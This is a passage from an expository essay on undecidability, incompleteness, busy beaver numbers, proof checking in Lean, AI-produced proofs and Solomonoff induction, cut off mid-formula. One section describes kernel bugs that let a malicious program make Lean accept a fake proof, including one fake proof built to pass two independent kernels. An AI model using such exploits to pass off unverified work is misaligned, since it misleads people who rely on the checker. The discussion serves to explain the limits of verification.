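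The second incompleteness theorem, that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, takes one more step. Peano arithmetic can prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then it has no proof of *G*", and "it has no proof of *G*" is equivalent to *G*. If Peano arithmetic also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove *G*, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The same holds for every consistent theory with listable axioms that includes enough arithmetic. A theory's proof of its own consistency would have been circular by Sextus's standards anyway. Hilbert, however, had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories from weaker and safer assumptions, and a theory that can't prove its own consistency with all of its axioms can't do so with only some of them.

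### Tarski's theorem on defining truth

Arithmetic can express "program *P* halts", even though no procedure can decide this for every *P*. Tarski proved in 1933 that arithmetic cannot even express which of its own sentences are true, meaning that no arithmetical formula holds of exactly the numbers that encode true sentences. Suppose, for contradiction, that there were such a formula, True(*x*).

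1. Some formulas have a blank for a number, such as "*x* is even". Give each of these formulas a number of its own.
2. Let *D*(*x*) be the formula "filling the blank in formula number *x* with the number *x* gives a sentence that is not true". Filling in a blank is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it, and the supposed formula True(*x*) takes care of "true".
3. *D*(*x*) has a blank too, so it has a number, *d*.
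4. Fill the blank in *D* with *d*. The resulting sentence, *D*(*d*), is true exactly when filling the blank in formula number *d* with *d* gives a sentence that is not true. But formula number *d* is *D*, so the sentence in question is *D*(*d*) itself.

*D*(*d*) is therefore true exactly when it is not true, which is impossible. The formula True(*x*) can't exist.

The construction reproduces the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", with numbers in place of the words "this sentence". The paradox is a puzzle in English because English has a word "true" that applies to English sentences. Arithmetic avoids the contradiction because it has no such word. A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic, but the same argument shows that it cannot define truth for its own sentences.

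### How difficulty grows with quantifiers

In the 1940s, Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski independently sorted the sentences of arithmetic by the quantifiers at the front. Logicians call this classification the arithmetical hierarchy. Its lower levels and arithmetic as a whole compare as follows.

| Form of the sentences | Example | What a procedure can do for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| No unlimited quantifier | 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 | decide them by calculating |
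| "There is a number …" | Program *P* halts | semi-decide whether they are true |
| "For every number …" | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) | semi-decide whether they are false |
| "For every number there is a number …" | There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two | not even reach every answer in the limit |
| Any number of quantifiers | All the sentences above | not even reach every answer in the limit, and arithmetic cannot define which are true |

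The levels describe the difficulty of whole classes of sentences, and a single sentence can be much easier to decide than its class. For example, "For every number there is a larger number" has two quantifiers but is obviously true.

For sentences with one quantifier, a procedure can guess and revise its guess at most once, as with halting, so their truth is limit-computable. For sentences with two alternating quantifiers, truth is not limit-computable in general. Turing's question about infinitely many digits is of this kind, because a program prints infinitely many digits if *for every* number *n* *there is* a step by which it has printed *n* digits. Suppose a guesser takes any program and produces an endless sequence of guesses, "yes" or "no", about whether the program prints infinitely many digits. Programmers have standard methods for giving a program access to its own text, so we can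 write a program *R* that runs the guesser on *R*'s own text and prints a digit each time the guess is "no". If the guesses settle on "no", *R* prints infinitely many digits. If they settle on "yes", *R* eventually stops printing. The guesser therefore fails on *R*, because it either settles on the wrong answer or never settles.

Tarski's theorem gives a shorter proof that arithmetical truth as a whole is not limit-computable, meaning that no program can eventually settle on the right answer for every sentence of arithmetic, even if it may revise its guesses. The halting problem can be solved in this way. Suppose such a program exists for arithmetic, and let *g*(*S*, *n*) be its *n*th guess about a sentence *S*, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Then *S* is true exactly when there is a number *N* such that *g*(*S*, *n*) = 1 for every *n* greater than *N*. Arithmetic can describe the run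 of any program, so it can express this condition. It would then have a formula defining its own truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

Hamkins and Nenu explain in their account of Turing's reasoning that a procedure for deciding sentences that begin "there is a number", the lowest level of the hierarchy, would also decide every level above it. To decide whether for every *k* there is an *n* with some property, one could write a program that tries *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, uses the procedure to decide each "there is an *n*", and halts at the first *k* for which the answer is "no". The claim that this program halts also begins "there is", so the same procedure would decide it. Repeating the construction would deal with any number of quantifiers.

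### Busy beaver numbers

These proofs do not show how complicated a program must be before its behaviour becomes hard to settle. A game that the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962 gives some idea. The goal is to find, among all Turing machines with a given number of rules, the one that runs longest before halting (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In the usual version, a machine with *n* states reads and writes only zeros and ones and starts on a tape full of zeros. The busy beaver number BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps any such machine takes before halting.

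Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could find out whether a machine with *n* states ever halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(*n*) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt. A program that computed BB(*n*) for every *n* would thus decide whether any machine halts on a blank tape. This is as hard as the general halting problem, because a programmer can build an input into the machine. No such program therefore exists. Even an upper bound on BB(*n*) would be enough, so the busy beaver numbers eventually outgrow every sequence that a program can compute.

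Each individual value of the Busy Beaver function is a number, though, and mathematicians have found the first five. *BusyBeaver(5) is now known to be 47,176,870* recounts that Radó and his student Shen Lin proved that the first three are 1, 6 and 21, and that Allen Brady determined the fourth, 107. In 1990 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians did not prove until 2024 that no other five-state machine halts later.

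An online collaboration called bbchallenge determined the fifth Busy Beaver value with a computer-checked proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof enumerates 181,385,789 machines and settles whether each one halts. The collaboration wrote the proof for Coq, a proof-checking program now called Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin of busy beaver research, Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for two difficult machines. Those two were also translated within the month.

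Six states may be too many for present methods. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the value as unsolved in November 2026. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, which bbchallenge contributors discovered in June 2024. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, and it halts if the odd results ever number more than twice the even ones. If odd and even results turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will never halt, but proving this means solving a problem much like the one about Solomonoff's program. BB(6) is also enormous. The first of three towers of exponents has eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it. The second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. BB(6) is greater than the value of the third.

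Machines with slightly more states can encode well-known conjectures. Leng (2024) used Lean to verify a 27-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then reported that 25 states are enough. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running the 25-state machine.

Larger machines can search for contradictions in mathematics itself. Most mathematicians take Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, as the standard foundation for their subject, usually with an extra axiom called choice. A machine can go through every possible proof in ZF and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is sound, this machine never halts, so ZF doesn't prove that it halts. But ZF can't prove that it never halts either, because that would amount to ZF proving its own consistency. The statement that the machine halts is therefore *independent* of ZF, meaning that ZF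 neither proves nor refutes it.

In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine whose behaviour is independent of ZF, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then. By August 2025 the smallest machine had 432 states. Within ten days in October 2026, four people, some of them working with ChatGPT and Claude, reduced this to 335, 254, 230 and then 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov announced the 215-state machine on October 21, with a proof in Rocq that it works as intended, and it was still the wiki's record in early November. The figure is the same with or without the axiom of choice.

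The standard axioms of mathematics, ZF, can't establish whether a particular machine with 215 states halts, even though its instruction table has only 430 entries. ZF therefore can't prove the value of BB(215), because a proof that the machine never halts would follow from that value. The proof of the value of BB(5) can be carried out in ZF, so the smallest busy beaver number whose value ZF can't prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it is no later than BB(20).

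The number of states depends on the axioms. On November 16, 2026, another contributor, using ChatGPT, found a 192-state machine that halts exactly if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent (theHigherGeometer, 2026). This doesn't lower the record for ZF, because ZF can prove New Foundations consistent and therefore that this machine never halts. Similarly, a theory stronger than ZF can prove that the 215-state machine never halts, but that theory can't decide whether some other machine halts.

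### Do human minds escape these limits?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a sound theory *T* captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *T*'s sentence *G* is true. But *T* cannot prove *G*, so the mathematician can prove something that *T* cannot, which contradicts the assumption.

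The halting problem gives a similar result without any formal theory. Suppose a checker *H* never gives a wrong answer about whether a program halts on a given input. Let *Q* be a program that takes another program's text, uses *H* to check whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When *Q* runs on its own text, any answer from *H* would be wrong, so *H* never returns one and *Q* waits forever. A person can conclude from this that *Q* never halts on its own text, but *H* can't output that answer.

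Hilary Putnam had already published what became the standard reply, in 1960. The person's conclusion depends on knowing that *H* is sound. Without that knowledge, the person can prove only that *if* *H* is sound, *Q* never halts, and a program can prove this too. Likewise, *T* itself can prove that if *T* is consistent, Gödel's sentence *G* is true. It is easy to accept that a simple theory such as Peano arithmetic is sound. But a program that reproduced everything a human mathematician could prove might be millions of lines long, and nobody has given a reason to think people could see that it was sound by reading it. People also do no better than ZF with the 215-state machine. Most mathematicians believe it never halts because they believe ZF is consistent, but they can't prove ZF's consistency without assumptions beyond those of ZF.

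Another reply is that human mathematicians are not sound, and perhaps not even consistent. In 1893 Frege published axioms for arithmetic that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. If people's mathematical beliefs are inconsistent, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them, and a machine could have the same beliefs. Penrose answered that such errors are correctable, so the theorem should apply to what mathematicians would accept after correction. *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (Savelyev, 2020) gives this answer some support by extending both of Gödel's theorems to systems that, roughly speaking, may retract earlier statements, and that are meant to model human consistency. This weakens the reply to Lucas and Penrose based on human error. It doesn't answer Putnam's point, because a person would still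 have to know that the system's lasting statements were consistent.

People also have blind spots of the same kind as *G*. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, and it appears to be true. By Lucas's reasoning, this would make everyone else's mind superior to his.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He was inclined to believe the first, but he didn't think his theorems proved it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that even if Lucas's reasoning holds for any machine whose program we know, we may still be machines that can't find out which program we are running.

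## What a checker can do if it may answer "I do not know"

Any checker that must answer yes or no fails on the program *Q* from the halting problem. A checker that may abstain can answer "I do not know" about *Q* and remain sound, so it is limited in which questions it can answer. Imamura showed that in some subjects a sound checker that always finishes must abstain even on questions that a long enough search would settle.

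### Inseparable sets

Let *A* be the set of programs that print "yes" and halt when given their own text as input, and let *B* be the set of programs that print "no" and halt on that input. Many programs are in neither set, because they run forever or print something else. A *separator* is a set that contains all of *A* and nothing from *B*, and it may contain any of the other programs. *A* and *B* are *computably inseparable*, which means that no procedure decides membership in any separator.

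To prove this, suppose a procedure decides membership in some separator *S*. We could then write a program *R* that takes a program's text, uses the procedure to check whether the program is in *S*, and prints "no" if it is and "yes" if it is not. *R* always halts. If *R* is in *S*, then it prints "no" when run on its own text and so belongs to *B*, but *S* contains nothing from *B*. If *R* is not in *S*, then it prints "yes" when run on its own text and so belongs to *A*, but *S* contains all of *A*. Both cases are impossible, so the procedure does not exist.

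Imamura's lemma connects separators with abstention. Suppose a checker always finishes with "yes", "no" or "I do not know", and answers "yes" on everything in *A* and "no" on everything in *B*. The set of programs on which it answers "yes" contains all of *A* and nothing from *B*, so it is a separator. The set is also computable, because running the checker decides membership. But *A* and *B* are computably inseparable, so no such checker exists. Allowing a checker to abstain on the remaining programs makes no difference, because a separator may include or exclude any of them.

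A sound checker that always finishes must therefore abstain somewhere in *A* or *B*, and we can construct a case where it does. We ask the checker whether a given program prints "yes" when run on its own text, and build *R* from it as before, so that *R* prints "no" if the checker answers "yes" and prints "yes" otherwise. Either answer about *R* would be wrong, so the checker abstains, and *R* prints "yes" when run on its own text. Anybody can find this out by running *R*, which takes hardly longer than running the checker. The checker's author can add *R* as a special case, but the same construction then gives a new program on which the patched checker abstains.

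The same limit applies to formal theories. Let *T* be Peano arithmetic, or any consistent theory with listable axioms that includes it. If a program prints "yes" when run on its own text, *T* can prove that it does from the record of the run, and if it prints "no", *T* can refute the claim that it prints "yes". A checker that answered "yes" to everything *T* proves and "no" to everything *T* refutes would therefore separate *A* from *B*. No checker that always finishes can do this, whatever it answers for sentences that *T* neither proves nor refutes. Raymond Smullyan published the underlying result on theories in 1958, and Imamura claimed only to give a clearer account of what abstention can achieve, not a new theorem of computability theory.

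Searching through the proofs of *T* until either the sentence or its negation appears meets both conditions, but the search runs for ever on a sentence that *T* leaves open. To make it always finish, one can add a rule that calculates from each sentence how long to search before abstaining. The result is a checker of the kind Imamura considered. A longer time limit can let it answer more sentences, but with any computable limit it must abstain on some that *T* settles. It follows that no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof, so some theorems have proofs far longer than the theorems themselves.

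Imamura showed that for some harder pairs of sets, a sound checker cannot cover both sets even if it may run forever on other questions or revise each answer a finite number of times.

Imamura's theorem concerns only the worst case, so it is consistent both with a checker that abstains only on contrived programs like *R* and with one that abstains on most of what people ask.

### Theories that a procedure can decide

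A checker limited to a narrower subject can sometimes decide every sentence in it. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a procedure that decides every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. One such sentence is "Every number is either the sum of two equal numbers or one more than such a sum." Tarski found a procedure for sentences about the real numbers that use both addition and multiplication.

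Tarski's procedure removes quantifiers one at a time. For example, "There is a real number *x* such that *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0" is true exactly when *b*² − 4*c* is not negative, and the second condition no longer mentions *x*. Tarski showed how to find such a replacement for any quantifier, so eventually only a calculation with particular numbers remains. Statements about the real numbers are easier to decide than statements about the whole numbers, even though the reals include the whole numbers, because Tarski's language has no formula that picks out the whole numbers. It therefore cannot encode the run of a program. Presburger's language cannot either, because it lacks multiplication.

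Both procedures can be extremely slow. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any procedure for Presburger's sentences needs at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps on some sentences of length *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *c* were 1, a sentence of length ten could require a number of steps with 309 digits. For the real numbers, they proved a lower bound of the form 2^(*cn*). The method George Collins published in 1975, long the standard one, takes time doubly exponential in the number of variables. These are again worst cases, and engineers who check software routinely use programs that settle short sentences of Presburger's kind in a fraction of a second.

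Decidability helps a language model only if the model carries out a correct procedure. Imamura noted that the existence of an algorithm for a theory does not guarantee that a deployed model will answer questions about it correctly.

### Checking a proof that somebody else has found

Most mathematics falls outside the decidable theories. Even there, a computer can check a formal proof step by step. Searching for a proof is harder because nobody knows in advance how far to look.

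Leonardo de Moura started the proof language Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In Lean, a statement is a *type*, a precise specification, and a proof is an expression that has that type. A comparatively small program called the *kernel* works out the expression's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. A mathematician, a search program or a language model can produce the expression by any means, even guessing, because the kernel checks all of it.

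Until recently, most mathematicians avoided formal proofs because they took so long to write. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a working week. Assuming that a page of research takes twenty times as long, Cook calculated that a 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified a paper of that length in 17 hours. Without the factor of twenty, which is a guess, the human estimate would still be 6,640 hours.

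A kernel is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious ones, each of which let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this bug could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

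Ramana Kumar discovered the other bug, which did get past Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda, an independently written kernel, did not share this bug. But nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single fake proof could exploit both. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a repository about the Collatz conjecture passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The conjecture amounts to the claim that the halving-and-tripling program halts from every starting number.

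The fault was in the program, not in Lean's rules, so the theorem that proof checking is decidable still holds. But a single "accepted" is weaker evidence that a proof is valid when its author had a reason to cheat. A second kernel helps to the extent that its bugs differ from the first's, though Kumar's example shows that an attacker can look for a bug in each.

### Why AI proofs do not contradict undecidability

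A reliable proof checker makes it safe to search for proofs with an unreliable prover. In September 2026 OpenAI did this with the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize in 2000. The question is whether the equations of fluid motion can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how separate groups of AI agents received different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of breakdown 88 hours after the first agents started.

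This works in the same way as the search through the proofs of *T*, which looks for a proof of a sentence and a proof of its negation side by side. The agents chose where to look far more cleverly than a program that lists every proof in order of length, but both can succeed only on sentences that the axioms prove or refute, and both can run indefinitely without a result. OpenAI had also set agents to work on the other open Millennium problems and moved them to Navier–Stokes once it looked the most promising. The announcement contains no solutions to the others. That amounts to an answer of "I do not know", which is no reason to think that those problems can't be solved.

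More results followed in November. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three, all of which relied heavily on AI and came with Lean proofs. Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations. Alpöge also used an internal Anthropic model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann Hypothesis to a family of related functions. That proof existed only in Lean, and Tao expected mathematicians to take some time to extract its strategy.

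These problems are famous, but they make up a finite list, and undecidability does not prevent any particular conjecture from being settled. The same was true before 2026, when people were settling conjectures without AI.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess and Go. Chess has finitely many positions, so a large enough table could list the best move in each. The comparison fails because mathematics has infinitely many sentences, which no finite table could list, and by Turing's and Gödel's results no procedure can decide whether each one is true.

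### What an accepted proof certifies

Lean's kernel certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but it cannot check whether the statement matches what people meant. For example, "Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up" describes both OpenAI's theorem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and Alpöge and Buckmaster's theorem, in which there is no force. Someone who wants to know which theorem Lean has checked must read the formal statement.

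Formal statements can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system's translation of the claim that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under multiplication and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The translation reads almost word for word like the original. But Lean's mathematical library assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies all the conditions but does not contain the identity. The original claim assumed that the matrices had true inverses, and the translation lost that assumption.

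Zhang and colleagues tested systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% of the 227 also passed a comparison of meaning by two language models. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that were well-formed but rejected, and by majority judged 54 of them to be real errors. An agent that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it will sometimes change the claim. Access to Lean's error messages, without any other tools, raised the number of well-formed translations from 54 to 203, but it also raised the number that were well-formed and rejected from 9 to 76.

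Newer models did much better. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 well-formed translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review attributed only 4 of the rejections to translation errors. Most of the rest were mistakes by the judge. The reviewers were two AI models, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training. So this is good evidence of a large improvement, but it doesn't establish the remaining error rate.

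A translation can also preserve the theorem but change the proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean rightly accepted this proof, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Lean had accepted the original argument.

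Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the written paper controls a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They accepted that the Lean code proves the theorem and did not claim that the written proof was wrong. But they argued that the code does not verify the 166-page paper, which needs review like any other.

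Larger projects have had worse errors. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, who examined one of the books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of that book's target statements, but McCarthy could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

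*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposed detecting such errors by testing a translation's consequences. The system uses a language model to suggest statements that should follow from the informal claim, and others that should not. It translates these into Lean, then tries to determine whether the formal version has the same consequences. On a collection of 2,183 pairs with known errors, such as swapped quantifiers, it detected 89.6% of the faulty translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the good ones. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3% of the faulty translations. But the method has to translate the test statements too, so it relies on the kind of step it is meant to check. It also can't detect a difference in convention that changes none of the consequences it tests.

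Simpler programs look for counterexamples or for assumptions that contradict each other, which would leave a theorem with no cases to apply to. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) applied such tools to collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, and concluded that detecting many defects requires an understanding of meaning that current tools lack.

Bastounis and colleagues argued that no procedure can solve the problem in general. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution, and then uses *n* in a trivial calculation. If the equation has a solution for every whole number, no such *n* exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the definition. But Lean's library supplies 0 as the smallest member of an empty set, so a careless translation will pass. Whether *n* exists is a question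 of the form "is there a number such that, for every number, …?", and no procedure can decide all such questions, even if it is given the answer to every halting question.

Like the other undecidability results, this one describes the worst case. A human translator would face the same difficulty and would probably ask the author to prove that *n* exists. An automatic translator could do the same, which is a form of abstention.

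A formally proved theorem establishes an informal claim only if its statement and the definitions behind it match that claim. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state in Lean, while its proof took 17 million lines, so a person can still read the part the kernel cannot check.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A mechanical checker must read a written proof from beginning to end, but in the 1980s computer scientists found that a checker can sometimes avoid this by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited time exchanges messages with a *prover* that has unlimited computing power but whose answers may be false. The verifier chooses some of its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare for them.

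A formula with thirty parts has more than a billion combinations of true and false. A prover may claim to know how many of them make the formula true. In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check such a claim in about as many rounds as the formula has parts. They turned the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The number of combinations that make the formula true is then the sum of the arithmetic expression over all the combinations.

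The formula "*x* or *y*" is true for three of its four combinations. Suppose that a dishonest prover claims four.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as an expression in *x*. The honest reply is *x* + 1, which gives 1 for *x* = 0 and 2 for *x* = 1, a total of 3. To support a total of 4, the prover has to send something else, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The prover's expression gives 11, while the true one gives 6. The prover must now defend the claim that the sum over *y*, with *x* = 5, is 11.
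3. The verifier asks for the expression in *y* itself. The honest reply is 5 − 4*y*. The prover needs values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 that add up to 11, and sends 5 + *y*.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 7, and works out *x* + *y* − *xy* for *x* = 5 and *y* = 7 without help. The result is −23, but the prover's expression gives 12, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 0 in either round, because the false and true expressions agree there. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and the curves from longer formulas also meet at only a limited number of points. If the verifier picks from trillions of numbers, a false claim about a thirty-part formula of moderate length has less than one chance in a million of surviving. The verifier evaluates the expression once instead of a billion times. The method is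 not perfectly sound, since a lucky prover can deceive the verifier, but its error rate is known and can be made as small as anyone likes.

In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every question that a computer can decide, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the set of questions with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the set decidable in that much memory.

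A verifier can check still more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, as police question suspects in separate rooms. The provers may share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that shared notes could not, but do not let them send messages. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that the verifier can then check "yes" answers to exactly the questions that a procedure can semi-decide, a result known as MIP* = RE. These questions include whether a program halts. The verifier's time depends on the length of the program's text and not on how long the program runs, so in principle two provers could convince it that a six-state machine halts, even if the machine runs for BB(6) steps.

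This does not make halting decidable. If the program never halts, no provers can convince the verifier that it does more than half the time, and repeating the test can make their chance of success arbitrarily small. But when two provers fail, the verifier can't tell whether the program runs forever or the provers were too weak, so the failure justifies answering "I do not know" rather than "no". The provers may also need impossibly large amounts of time and entanglement.

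These guarantees depend on the verifier's last step, in which it calculates a result itself and compares it with the prover's answer. If the claim is that a minister met an ambassador, the verifier has no such result to calculate. Experiments in which language models debate claims like this before a judge therefore use the method of questioning untrusted provers without its proof of soundness.

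## Solomonoff induction: a complete predictor cannot be computable

In 1960 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a general method of forecasting, now called Solomonoff induction. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, which uses past observations to predict new ones.

The method predicts the next symbol in a sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that every inductive reasoning problem can take this form. A weather record, for example, becomes a sequence with a 1 for each wet day and a 0 for each dry one. Questions and answers can also form a sequence, as in Solomonoff's example of a list of mushroom descriptions, each followed by whether the mushroom is poisonous. Given a new description, the task is to find a probability for each possible answer.

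Such a method forecasts what the record will contain, which may not be the truth. If whoever compiled the list always mistook one harmless species for a poisonous one, the best forecast for that species is "poisonous". The method also can't choose between explanations that lead to the same forecasts, such as a Newtonian universe at rest and one in steady motion. Rathmanner and Hutter accepted this, because only the predictions matter for practical decisions, not the models behind them. But even perfect forecasts would leave some questions about truth unanswered.

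### Kolmogorov complexity

Solomonoff's method gives more weight to patterns that a short program can produce. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million symbols that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than sequences of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those sequences has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

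The complexity of a data source, such as a biased coin, is likewise the length of the shortest program that calculates the probability of each symbol from the symbols before it.

The measure is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published it in 1965, but Solomonoff had introduced it in a 1964 paper. Solomonoff also proved the *invariance theorem*, that changing the programming language changes any string's complexity by at most a fixed amount. This amount is the length of a translator, because a program in one language will run in another if a translator is included with it.

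No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, we could write a program that uses it to examine every sequence in order of length and prints the first whose complexity is more than a billion bits. This program would be much shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a sequence that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print. If the procedure is longer than a billion bits, replacing a billion with a large enough number gives the same contradiction. Anyone can prove that a sequence has low complexity by producing a short program for it. Ruling out a shorter program is harder, because some of the candidates may run forever without printing anything.

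### Averaging over predictors

Solomonoff's method averages the forecasts of many predictors instead of picking the single shortest program that fits the data. A predictor with a description of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*).

- The *coin* predictor always gives a 1 a probability of 0.5. Suppose its description takes one bit, so it starts with a weight of 0.5.
- The *mostly ones* predictor always gives a 1 a probability of 0.75. Its description takes two bits, so it starts with a weight of 0.25.
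- The *alternating* predictor is certain that the sequence is 010101 and so on. It also takes two bits and starts with a weight of 0.25.

The mixture's first forecast for a 1 is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, which is about 0.44. If the first symbol is a 0, the update multiplies each weight by the probability its predictor gave to a 0, giving 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.25. Dividing these by their total makes the weights add up to one again. The table continues the calculation, with rounded numbers.

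| Symbols so far | Weight of coin | Weight of mostly ones | Weight of alternating | Forecast for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 01 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 010 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0101 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

If the fifth symbol were a 1, the alternating predictor's weight would fall to zero and stay there. The coin predictor would then have a weight of 0.70 and the mostly-ones predictor 0.30.

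The mixture can't keep making bad forecasts for an alternating sequence. The alternating predictor starts with a weight of one quarter and gives that sequence a probability of one, so the mixture gives it a probability of at least one quarter, however long it continues. This probability is also the product of the probabilities that the mixture forecast for each symbol that occurred. Each forecast of one half or less would at least halve the product, so there can be at most two.

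Data can't separate explanations that make the same predictions. Suppose the mixture included another program for the alternating sequence, ten bits longer than the first. It would start with 1/1,024 of the first program's weight. Every new symbol would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio would still be 1/1,024 after a million symbols. The preference for the shorter program comes entirely from the starting weights.

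Solomonoff's *universal mixture* includes every predictor that a program can express. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it by numbering the predictors and giving predictor number *i* a weight of 2^(−*K*(*i*)), where *K*(*i*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *i*. An equivalent definition uses a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the probability of a sequence *x* as

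*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−|*p*|) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*,

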